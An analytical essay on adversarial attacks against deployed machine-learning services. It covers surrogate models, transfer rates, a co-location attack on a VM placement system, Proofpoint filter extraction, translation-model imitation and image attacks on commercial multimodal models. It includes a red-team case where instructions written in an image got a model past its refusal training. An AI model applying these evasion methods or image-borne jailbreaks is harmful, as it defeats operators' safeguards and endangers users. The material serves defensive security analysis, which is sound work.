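A success rate isn't very informative when attackers hold the exact model. Zhang and colleagues' search starts from an input that the model gets wrong, so it always ends with one. Its results vary in the size of the change and in whether the changed input is valid.

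Query counts matter much more to an attacker who has only the live service than to one who can work offline. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020) cites an attack that succeeded 95.5% of the time, with a mean of 104,342 queries. At one query per second, that is about 29 hours for one adversarial example. According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take less than 17 minutes at the same rate.

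The 2020 paper also describes a surrogate attack on several cloud image-recognition services. It needed only one or two queries and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attackers had access only to the services' interfaces, not their training data.

Querying is especially slow when the target forecasts something over time, such as computing demand in a data centre. Xiao, Yang and colleagues point out in *Learn from Adversarial Examples* that existing black-box attacks on forecasting models have to query the target continuously. If a forecaster takes one reading every five minutes, 1,000 readings take about three and a half days. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the same readings through it immediately. *Robustness of Workload Forecasting Models in Cloud Data Centers* (2024) examines attackers with this white-box access.

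The table sets out the published figures. Those from before 2025 are history, since both the attacks and the services have changed.

| Attacker holds | Offline work | Queries to the live service while searching | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Search the exact model, starting from real examples | None | No success rate for an attack; Microsoft hasn't published one for the Azure exercise |
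| Model only | Search the exact model from invented or borrowed examples | None | Always finds an example, with changes about twice the minimum (Zhang and colleagues, history) |
| Data only | Train and search a surrogate | None if the data have labels | Over 90% with one or two queries, using a surrogate made without the services' data (*Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, history) |
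| Query access only | None, unless the attacker trains a surrogate on the answers | 104,342 on average in older work; typically under 1,000 now | 95.5% for the older attack (history) |

The third row probably understates what stolen data are worth, because the attackers in that study didn't have the services' own data.

### An attack on a cloud's placement system

Researchers have applied these methods to the kind of system that Microsoft's team attacked. *Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning-Based Resource Provisioning Systems* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a customer gets a virtual machine placed on the same physical machine as a chosen victim's. The attacker can then slow the victim down or try to steal secrets through the shared hardware. *Security Threats in Cloud Rooted from Machine Learning-Based Resource Provisioning Systems* (Makrani,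 Sayadi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account by some of the same researchers, gives more detail about the tests.

The target was PARIS, a system from the University of California, Berkeley. PARIS runs an application briefly, takes 20 measurements of how it uses the processor, memory, disk and network, and chooses a server configuration with nine parts. It predicts with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees.

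The researchers assumed an attacker with black-box access, who could submit virtual machines and see where they went. They recorded PARIS's choices for nearly 11,000 applications and trained neural networks to imitate them, one for each part of the configuration. The surrogate matched PARIS's choices 92.7% of the time. Unlike the forest it imitates, the surrogate has a gradient, so the researchers could use a method similar to the fast gradient sign method.

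A program running beside the malicious code changes the measurements by putting extra load on the processor, memory or disk. It first imitates the victim's application, so that PARIS will choose the same kind of server for both. In one published example, this raised the similarity between the two profiles to 78%. If the attacker's machine ends up somewhere else, the attacker shuts it down and submits another. Once it is next to the victim, the program changes its behaviour to look harmless to the monitoring system, which would otherwise move one of the two machines.

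Makrani and colleagues tried eight attacks against 20 applications on a cluster of 40 machines. A crude denial-of-service attack used up a resource completely, which would lead the cluster to move the victim away. The disguised version stayed below full use of the resource but still put pressure on the victim.

Neither paper gives a success rate. Makrani and colleagues rate each attack from one to three stars for each type of victim, and Nazari and colleagues say only "a high percentage of cases". A percentage would also need to come with the number of attempts. If a single attempt has a 20% chance of landing next to the victim, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

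The 92.7% figure measures the surrogate's accuracy, not the attack's success, and it isn't clear what was counted. If it is the average accuracy across the nine parts and the errors are independent, the surrogate gets the whole configuration right about half the time (0.927⁹ ≈ 0.51).

The test cluster also made the attack look easier than it would be in a public cloud. It had 12 types of server, with two to six machines of each, so an attacker who got the right type had narrowed the victim's location to at most six machines. A large provider may have thousands of identical machines. And the researchers trained their surrogate on PARIS's own measurements. An outside customer would have to take similar measurements, which might not match.

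### Does hardening the placement model help?

Nazari and colleagues reviewed 12 defences but didn't test any of them. Researchers developed most of them for image recognition, and several need inputs with thousands of similar features, such as an image's pixels, while PARIS has 20 quite different ones. Nazari and colleagues gave eight of the defences only one star for their likely value in resource provisioning. They gave the highest rating, four stars, to a method that checks each input for signs of tampering and corrects it before it reaches the model.

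Adversarial training, one of the eight, adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Nazari and colleagues argue that an attacker can calculate new examples against the retrained model.

Salmi and Bogucka tested adversarial training in their simulation of a system that places tasks on small computers near the user. Before the attack, the system dropped 6% of tasks, which means it finished them too late or with too many transmission errors. The attack sent demanding tasks to weaker virtual machines and raised the drop rate to 38%. After adversarial training, the rate was 6% again.

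This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the hardened system faced much the same kind of attack it was trained on, with the same limit on the size of a change. Salmi and Bogucka don't describe a second round in which the attacker studies the hardened system and tries again, as Nazari and colleagues expect a real attacker to do.

The first round may also have been too easy. Salmi and Bogucka's attacker is supposed to discover the boundaries between groups by sending queries, but the equations for this step already contain the boundaries' coefficients. Someone who had stolen the model would know these coefficients, but an outsider would have to estimate them first.

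### Looking for failures in a real allocator

In *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator*, Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues (2025) had the trained models and three days of production records from a large public cloud, which is the access an attacker would most like to have. They don't name the cloud, but eight of the eleven researchers work at Microsoft. They carried out no attacks and wanted to help the cloud's operator find weaknesses.

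The allocator places virtual machines for the cloud company's own teams, so it somewhat resembles the service in the Azure exercise. One tree ensemble predicts whether a virtual machine will use at least 65% of its processor capacity, and another predicts whether it will run for more than two hours. A packing rule then chooses a server. If the first model predicts too little use, the rule puts too many virtual machines on one server, and the operator has to move some while they are running.

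The researchers' search had two stages:

1. A solver looked for sequences of 200 requests, and plausible predictions about them, that would overload as many servers as possible. It couldn't handle all 200 at once, even in 24 hours, so the researchers gave it five at a time and carried the state of the servers forward.
2. A second solver worked backwards from each prediction to a request that would produce it. It started with shortened versions of the trees and restored branches only where the short version gave a wrong answer. This found every feasible combination within an hour, while a search of the full trees found 57% in the same time.

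The worst sequences carried up to four times the risk that the operator found by replaying old requests. Shuffling their order only lowered this to about 3.5 times, so the mix of requests mattered more than the timing. About 46% of the risky feature combinations already appeared in the production records.

The harm an attacker could do with the same method is hard to estimate. An attacker would control only some of the requests, whereas the solver chose all of them. But the solver had to keep the models' error rates realistic, while an attacker could choose to submit only requests that the models get wrong.

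The attacker also has an advantage that doesn't exist in image recognition, where the content of a photograph is fixed before the model classifies it. A new virtual machine's workload is not yet determined when the model predicts it, so an attacker can submit a request that looks like light use and then run the machine at full load. The prediction would be wrong even if the model were robust to small changes in its inputs.

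Bostandoost and colleagues found that the processor model mattered most, and that making it 10% more accurate would halve the risk. They also suggest ignoring its predictions in the range of one feature where most of the problems occurred, and reserving resources cautiously for those requests. This should work well against accidents, but an attacker with a copy of the model could look for bad predictions outside that range. The operator could always reserve the full amount that users request, but would then lose the savings from oversubscription.

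## Why does an attack prepared offline succeed or fail against the live service?

An attack prepared offline succeeds if the live service makes the same mistake as the copy of the model the attacker worked on. It can fail because the owner has retrained the model, the service alters the input before the model receives it, or a later check catches it. Attackers can allow for some of this by changing an input more than is needed to fool the copy. They can also test a few inputs on the live service before relying on them.

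### What differs between the copy and the service

In the linear example from earlier, the model is

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1

and the service flags anything that scores above 0. The original input scores 0.7. If the attacker moves each feature by e = 0.22, the copy gives a score of 0.7 − 3.5 × 0.22 = −0.07, and the input passes. Suppose the owner has since retrained the model and the bias has moved from −1 to −0.8. Every input now scores 0.2 higher, so this one scores 0.13 and the service flags it. The owner may have retrained the model only to keep up with new data, without knowing about the attack.

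Many services also compress or round their inputs. Suppose this one rounds each feature to the nearest 0.5. The altered input (0.78, 0.72, 0.18) becomes (1, 0.5, 0) and scores 0.5, because rounding undoes the changes to the first two features. But with e = 0.26, the altered input rounds to (0.5, 1, 0), which scores −1. Rounding removes small changes but enlarges bigger ones, so it can help an attacker who knows about it.

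A service may calculate some features itself. If x₃ comes from the customer's history, it stays at 0.4 whatever the attacker submits, and the input with e = 0.22 scores 0.04. According to MITRE, Kaspersky's antivirus product instead calculated features on the customer's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud. Researchers reverse-engineered the local part, learned which features the model used, and trained a surrogate on the product's verdicts. Most of the malicious files they prepared with the surrogate evaded the real detector.

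The table gives the score for three sizes of change. The service flags any score above 0.

| Change to each feature (e) | On the copy | Bias moved to −0.8 | Service sets x₃ | Features rounded to nearest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.26 | −0.21 | −0.01 | −0.08 | −1 |
| 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −1 |

An attacker who expects the live score to be up to m higher than the copy's score needs

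e = (0.7 + m) / 3.5

For m = 0.2, this is about 0.257. Choosing 0.3 covers every difference in the table, but it is 50% larger than the 0.2 that the copy requires. Larger changes can spoil what the attacker is trying to deliver. For example, a spammer who adds too many office words ends up with an advertisement nobody understands.

Differences can also add up. With both the new bias and a fixed x₃, the input with e = 0.26 scores 0.12 and fails, although it would have succeeded with either difference alone.

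Companies usually introduce differences between the offline setup and the live service for reasons other than stopping attacks. They retrain models to keep them accurate, compress images to save space, and calculate features centrally because the data are there. Any of these can also be a deliberate defence, for instance if the designer chooses a feature because customers can't set it.

Second models and human review are more often deliberate defenses. An attacker with a copy of one model may know nothing about the second. A human reviewer may notice at once that a message makes no sense, but can look at only a few messages. If a service handles a million requests a day and its reviewers can read 500, they see one in 2,000, so their chance of seeing an attack depends heavily on how the service picks those 500. Rate limits control costs as well as abuse. They slow down an attacker who is copying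 a model by querying it, but have little effect on someone submitting five examples prepared offline.

### Testing before the final replay

An attacker can learn from a few tests on the live service whether the offline copy is good enough, even without knowing how the two differ. Microsoft's team tested its examples on the production system before the replay that ended the Azure exercise, and the researchers who attacked Kaspersky's detector tested their files on the real product.

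Testing also gives the defenders evidence to examine. The service flags a failed test, so the input may go straight to an analyst, who can look for similar inputs from the same account. Successful tests may leave traces too. An input with a score of −0.07 is only just below the threshold, and a group of such inputs from a new account would be worth checking. A safety margin makes this check less useful because it moves the inputs further from the threshold.

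An attacker can raise an attack's success rate by first testing the examples on the live service and keeping only those that work. Suppose an attacker prepares 50 examples offline, tests them all on the service and finds that 11 work. If the attacker replays only those 11 and the service hasn't changed, the replay's success rate should be close to 100%, although only 22% of the offline examples transferred.

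An attacker can also use the result of each attempt to adjust the next. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares two ways of carrying an attack from one malware detector, the surrogate, to another, the target. One replays samples that worked on the surrogate, and the other trains a program on the surrogate to choose alterations, then lets it continue on the target. When the detectors used the same features but different types of model, the replayed samples evaded detection for 44.7% of the malware within twenty queries, compared with 87.4% for the trained program. The program overtook the replayed samples after about two queries. A service that allows an attacker even a few tries may therefore be much easier to evade than a test with fixed examples suggests.

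### How certain is a transfer rate?

Suppose a team replays 20 examples and 14 succeed. The observed rate is p = 0.7, but 20 is a small sample. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 20 and z = 1.96, the range is about 48% to 85%, so the service might let through anywhere from about half to most examples of this kind.

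This calculation assumes that the examples are independent. If they are ten pairs of nearly identical inputs, and both members of a pair always get the same result, the team has in effect seen seven successes in ten, and the range widens to about 40% to 89%. Attackers often make examples by varying one that already works, so red teams should report how many different starting points they used as well as the total number of examples.

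### The copy of Proofpoint's email filter

Will Pearce and Nick Landers attacked Proofpoint's filter with a surrogate model built from scores the filter had exposed. The programme entry for their conference talk, DerbyCon's *42* (2019), dates the talk to 7 September 2019. Pearce and Landers published the scored data and the code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019).

Each email's header contained several scores, so the two researchers used correlation to find the one that best reflected the email's overall safety. This score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails. They trained a neural network to predict it from the words in an email, ignoring their order. From this copy of the scoring system, they learned which words affected the score. According to MITRE, words that scored well included "calculation" and "asset", while "software" and "unsub" scored badly.

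An outsider could collect scores without a mailbox at the target company. Some customers' mail servers returned messages sent to addresses that didn't exist, and the returned messages contained the scores.

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for the flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue, covers the product up to 8 September 2019, the day after the talk. In Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low severity, and gave several reasons why the attack would be difficult in practice:

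- The copied score was an interim one that the product didn't use directly to block spam.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- The vast majority of customers also used a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and scored emails differently for each recipient.

The point about the second engine is the most convincing, because a message that reaches the attacker's test mailbox may not reach anyone else's if each recipient has different scores. The five-minute updates are less reassuring, because changing the rules isn't the same as retraining the model, and an attacker can test a message just before sending it. Pearce and Landers chose the interim score because it was related to the filter's spam and phishing scores, so a better interim score probably improved an email's chances of delivery but couldn't guarantee it.

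MITRE reports that the malicious emails bypassed the real filter but gives no success rate, so it's hard to tell how much Proofpoint's other defences helped. Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to invalid addresses before it reached their own servers, which would stop the returned messages. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint said wouldn't make the product any less effective.

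### The imitation of three translation services

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) gives the transfer rates that are missing from the Proofpoint case. The Berkeley researchers copied the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They treated the services' designs and training data as unknown, although MITRE's record says they identified both from published papers. In a preliminary experiment, they found that matching the original's design and training data mattered little. A copy that differed in both scored 33.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match a reference, against 34.6 for the original.

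For each service, the researchers submitted about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a model on the German translations. The copies were nearly as good as the services:

| Service | Service's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Transfer of word changes | Transfer of nonsense inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

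The researchers used the copy's gradient to choose small edits to the English sentence that would change a word in the translation. In one example, changing 100°F to 102°F in a cry for help made Google translate the temperature as 22°C. They also looked for gibberish that the services would translate as a threat or an insult. Both attacks worked on the copies for more than three-quarters of the 200 test sentences, but far fewer examples worked on the live services. A copy can score almost as well as a service overall and still make different mistakes.

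The true transfer rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones. Wallace and colleagues define the rate as the share of successful attacks on the copy that also work on the service, but the published percentages appear to be shares of all 200 sentences. For the Systran copy, the word changes worked on 154 sentences. The published rate of 23.0% equals 46 out of 200, and no whole number out of 154 gives that percentage. If so, 46 of the 154 successful attacks transferred, or about 30%.

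Copying the service helped attacks transfer. When the researchers instead prepared attacks on a model trained only on public data, 8.8% transferred to Google's service, about half the rate for attacks prepared on the copy.

The researchers also looked for phrases that would disrupt almost any sentence. One made Bing drop the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 tests. The 95% Wilson interval is about 67% to 83%, which is too narrow because the 100 sentences combined just ten openings with ten endings. On Systran, adding the German word for "see" seven times produced translations almost unrelated to the original translations, with a BLEU score of 5.46 against them. Adding seven random word fragments instead gave a score of about 60.

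Buying the translations through the official services would have cost about $12,800 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that collecting them from a free web demonstration would cost about $10 in computer time, since many demonstrations had no rate limit. With a limit of 1,000 sentences per account per day, collecting them would have taken almost 4,500 days with one account, or 45 days with a hundred.

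The researchers reported their findings to all three companies and proposed a defence to them. The service would generate 100 translations of each sentence and sometimes return a slightly different one, chosen to mislead a model trained on it. In a simulation, the strongest setting cut the attacks' transfer rate from 38% to 27%. That is a modest gain for so much extra computing, and the defence also makes translations slightly worse for honest customers. The published attacks worked in April 2020, and the companies have probably replaced those models several times since.

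### Transfer to commercial models in 2025 and 2026

Attacks now transfer much more often to commercial models that describe images. Jia, Qin and colleagues altered photographs so that a model would describe a different picture of their choosing (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026). They changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They prepared the changes on five openly available surrogate models, without needing access to the commercial models' internals.

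The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each commercial model. GPT-4o compared the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture, and an attack counted as successful if the similarity score was at least 0.5.

| Developer | Models in the main test | Newer models, tested in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; Terra: 59.6%; Sol: 61.4% |
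| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4%; Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9%; 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

The six models in the main test averaged 75.0%, compared with 86.3% for six open models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found weaker transfer to commercial models and attributed it to a larger difference between the surrogate and the target.

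Transfer rates depended heavily on the attack method. Seven earlier attacks averaged between 0.1% and 58.9% on the same six commercial models, so a low rate may mean only that the researchers used a poor attack.

OpenAI's newer models were harder to fool than its older ones, and two of the earlier attacks the researchers repeated gave the same result. In a different test, judging whether a picture matched its caption, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models were harder to fool than small GPT-4.1 models. But Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than 3.5 Flash. These tests can't show whether OpenAI was trying to stop such attacks or the improvement came from other changes to its models.

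Jia and colleagues also tried altering the images before they reached the models. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, compressing the photographs as JPEGs lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, so the compression that Pearce and Severi had warned about was a fairly minor obstacle here. Using fewer shades of each colour lowered the rate to 77.8%. Jia and colleagues had prepared the attack for changes in the image by developing it on versions with different brightness and colours. Without those versions, its success rate fell to 67.5% even with no defence. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, lowered the full attack's rate to 60.5%, but it also blurs small print and other details that honest users may need.

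With no defence, the same attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on the set of 100 pairs and 75.0% on the set of 1,000. The pictures in the smaller set were probably just easier, since two of the earlier attacks also did about ten percentage points better on it. The researchers had also used 100 pairs to choose the attack's settings, which might otherwise explain the better result. Testing the same 100 pairs on six models gives 600 results but doesn't correct for easy pictures.

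Some claims of transfer to commercial models have much less evidence. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) gives examples of GPT-4V mistaking cats for dogs, from a trial it describes as limited in scale. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) reports a test with 50 images designed to make models write very long answers. GPT-4o wrote 22.7% more words than it did under an earlier attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 30.6% more. Those figures compare two attacks, so they don't measure how much longer the answers were than normal ones.

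Researchers often test attacks on security products against a simulated target. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) uses a random forest of 200 trees to imitate a commercial malware detector. Such a test can compare attacks with few resources, but its success rate doesn't apply to a product that has frequent updates and other checks.

*Breaking the Black Box* (2026) comes closer to real conditions, with surrogates of 11 Windows antivirus products. The researchers used only the products' verdicts of malicious or safe, so hiding the scores wouldn't have stopped them. They studied static detection, in which the product examines a file without running it. An antivirus product may also watch what a program does once it starts, and could then catch a file that passed the static check.

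## How far does the security of the model decide the security of the system?

The importance of the model's security depends on what the attacker wants. A thief can copy a model or its training data without fooling the model, so resistance to misleading inputs doesn't make theft harder. An attacker who wants wrong answers has to mislead some part of the service, so the model's resistance matters more. How much more depends mainly on how well the attack works without the model's files. Most people who have tested live services and published their views would still put ordinary security first.

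### The case for ordinary security

Anderson wrote in the abstract of his Enigma talk that access control and permissions "remain the most significant element for safeguarding ML systems". The Azure exercise supports him up to a point. Without broad read access, his team would have had neither the data nor the code for its offline work. But the team started with a login, so the exercise was always likely to reveal more about permissions than about the model. To cause an overload, the team also needed a model that would choose bad placements and a service that would act on them.

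Anderson and five co-authors later argued more broadly, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022), that researchers concentrate on the model, while attackers have to deal with a whole system. The paper, which has a co-author at Meta, describes how Facebook fights spam with four layers of defence.

| Layer | What Facebook looks for |
|---|---|
| Automation | Scripts and bots, including rapid repeated queries |
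| Access | Fake or stolen accounts and other improperly obtained permissions |
| Activity | Behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, such as acting too fast |
| Application | Forbidden content, such as nudity or hate speech |

Spammers have to get past all four layers, and when Facebook blocks them they usually can't tell which one caught them. A further stage decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human or wait, so the same post may get different responses on different days. Most research on evading spam detectors assumes a single model whose verdict the attacker can see.

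Suppose each layer misses 30% of spam and the layers fail independently. Then 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, gets through. A spammer who finds a way to fool the content model every time raises this to 0.3³, or 2.7%. (The numbers are invented, and Facebook's real layers share information, so they aren't independent.)

The first three layers are much less useful against a real person who posts hate speech from their own account at a normal pace, so Facebook depends mostly on the content model. Apruzzese and colleagues say such models "can really shine" in this case, but they don't publish how often any of the layers fails.

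A system can fail even when its model is right. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack that uses a picture whose content changes when the service shrinks it. The model correctly labels the shrunken picture, but a person looking at the original sees something else. In another attack, researchers made self-driving cars stop by showing them flat images of people. This attack succeeded because of the developers' sensible policy that the cars should stop for human shapes.

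In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) looked for weaknesses in deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined several models' outputs. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next had to process data it wasn't designed for. Improving each model's accuracy didn't fix these errors.

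They also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. A service could therefore defend itself by cutting off users after several suspicious inputs. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. An attacker limited to three attempts succeeds about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), while one with 50 attempts almost always succeeds. An attacker with many accounts can start again after each lockout, so this defence works only if accounts are hard to get.

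Most of these researchers worked at Microsoft Research. They don't name the products or count the vulnerabilities, so it's hard to know what "often" and "seldom" mean here. Their study is still useful because outsiders rarely get such access.

### What researchers have tested

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% considered only neural networks, 80% used benchmarks, and only 20%, or about 18 papers, included experiments on real machine-learning systems. Most (63%) dealt with images, and 5% with malware, phishing or network intrusions. More than a quarter didn't mention costs.

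These choices make it hard to apply the results to a service like Azure's. Companies keep a lot of their data in tables and often use decision trees to analyse it, and a request for a virtual machine has little in common with a photograph. But the review only measures what researchers study, so it can't show where services are weak. A shortage of experiments on real systems could mean that their models are safer than the literature suggests, or that nobody has tested them properly.

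### Simple attacks on the model

There is fairly good evidence that attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then had more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In their study of a commercial phishing detector, mentioned earlier, the most common tricks among the 100 evasive pages were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these requires computing a gradient, although the researchers say they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages.

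The study's sample came from pages the detector had marked as uncertain. If an attacker had fooled the detector completely, it would have confidently rated the page safe, and the page wouldn't have been in the sample. The study may therefore have missed the most effective attacks, whatever method produced them.

Even the crude tricks in the phishing study were attacks on the model, and better storage permissions would not stop a page with a blurred logo from evading detection. The study is a good reason to limit spending on defences that cover only tiny, calculated changes to an image, but it doesn't justify neglecting the model.

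Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's AI red team tested a model that takes both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. Although the attack required no calculations, the weakness it exploited was in the model's safety training.

Simple attacks aren't always cheap. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners, two specialists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Counting queries would make the winners' attack look cheaper, although it probably took much more skilled work.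 (They had deliberately waited to see how others did, so not all of the 42 days were work.)

On Security Unlocked in 2021, Anderson considered the risk of such attacks widespread but thought the threat existed only in niche areas. People trying to get around content moderation, for example, may not know or care that they are attacking a model. He expected attackers to turn to algorithms once better security made guessing less effective, but he didn't know whether that would take one year or five. Attacks that transfer between models have improved a good deal since then, so attackers may now be more willing to use algorithms.

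### When does a robust model pay for itself?

A robust model is one that an outsider can't reliably mislead. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies shouldn't start by building a robust model. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

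They compare the costs with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. If every mistake costs the same, the expected costs per input are

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

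robust model: 1 − A + z

The two models have equal overall accuracy when z = pA, where z is the accuracy lost by using the robust model, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

The result changes a lot if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs k times as much, the break-even point is

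z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 10, the robust model can lose about 8.7 percentage points and still be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs can be this unequal. For example, a bank may recover some of the money from a mistaken loan, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

In a service like Azure's, attacks might be very rare but expensive. If one request in a million is an attack and the robust model loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, a successful attack has to cost about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary bad placement for the robust model to be worth using. An attack that takes down an important customer's system might cost that much, but one that slows a few test machines probably wouldn't. The formula also leaves out the cost of training.

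Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of predictions to estimate how common attacks are. If a company checks 300 and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This works for frequent attacks such as spam, but not for attacks that use only a few prepared requests. If there are five such requests among a million, a sample of 300 has only about a 0.15% chance of including one.

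They recommend cheaper defences first, such as requiring a credit card or security key from users, or retraining the model every quarter so that prepared attacks stop working. But they think companies should plan for robustness in the long term, because as a company closes the easier routes, attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest one left. Governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should start sooner.

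### When an ordinary account can read the model

Raff and colleagues call evasion with full knowledge of the model "impractical" because anyone with that much access probably has an easier way to do harm. For example, someone who can alter a medical scan without detection could more easily alter the patient's record.

This argument assumes that the attacker can change data as well as read it. The Azure team could only read the training data, so a misleading request may well have been the easiest way to use that access to do damage. Where ordinary employees can read the files, the white-box assumption that researchers use as a worst case is fairly realistic.

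The Azure exercise isn't among the eight cases that Raff and colleagues examine. They took most of their cases from ATLAS but left out those with no other detailed source, which may explain the omission. They do recommend robust methods in two cases: Cylance, which put its model on customers' computers, and the Clearview leak, where outsiders could have obtained what they needed for a white-box attack.

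Evtimov and colleagues accept that knowing the weights allows strictly stronger attacks, because calculating the gradient directly is still the most efficient way to find adversarial examples for a neural network. The designers they met understandably preferred to keep their systems secret, but secrecy gives little protection if hundreds of ordinary accounts have access to the details.

### Restricting access or hardening the model

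Closing the route to the files doesn't necessarily stop the attack, because the attacker can train a surrogate instead. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 chance of gaining an account, and the account has a 0.8 chance of being able to read the model files. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.63 with the files and 0.2 without them. The overall chance is

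P = a[rs + (1 − r)q]

where a is the chance of gaining an account, r the chance that it can read the files, s the success rate with the files and q the success rate without them.

The company could restrict the files so that r falls to 0.1, or it could harden the model, which in this example halves both success rates.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.2) | 0.272 |
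| Restrict the files | 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.2) | About 0.12 |
| Harden the model | 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.315 + 0.2 × 0.1) | About 0.14 |
| Both | 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.315 + 0.9 × 0.1) | About 0.06 |

Restricting the files makes them one-eighth as likely to be readable, but the overall chance of a successful attack falls by only a little more than half, because most of the attackers who can't read the files try the other method. That method's contribution to the overall chance rises from 0.02 to 0.09, which is about three-quarters of the remaining risk.

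The two measures come out so close together that the ranking depends on the attack without files:

| Success rate without files | No change | Restrict the files | Harden the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

With these numbers, restricting the files is better if q is less than three-eighths of s. Published results fall on both sides of this threshold. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge, compared with 100% with full knowledge, which slightly favours restricting the files. The translation attacks by Wallace and colleagues transferred less often than that, which favours it more strongly. But Jia and colleagues' altered photographs fooled commercial models 75% of the time without access to the models' files, so restricting the files of a service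 that describes images would leave most of the problem in place.

The formula also assumes that an attacker without an account can do nothing. That is reasonable for an internal service but wrong for a spam filter, since anyone can send it an email. If people without accounts can use the attack that succeeds 20% of the time, the starting chance is 0.372. Restricting the files lowers it to about 0.22, while hardening the model lowers it to about 0.19, so hardening becomes the better choice.

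The effort each fix takes may matter more than either ranking. A company can often restrict access to a storage bucket quickly, but nobody has a reliable way to halve the success rate of every attack on a model. Restricting the files first would be sensible even when the calculation slightly favours hardening the model. The company could then see what an attacker can still do.

A check on the model's output, like the sanity checks Anderson recommended, can have the same effect in the formula as a more robust model. This is probably the best argument for looking at the whole system, since the check may be much cheaper than retraining.

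### An outdated video component

Microsoft's red team has also found ordinary security flaws in generative AI services. One video-processing service used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, that was vulnerable to server-side request forgery. This flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video file to reach internal resources and gain more privileges.

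The service's engineers updated FFmpeg to fix the known flaw and moved it to an isolated environment without network access to limit the damage from future flaws. Making the AI model more robust would not have fixed the flaw or limited that damage.

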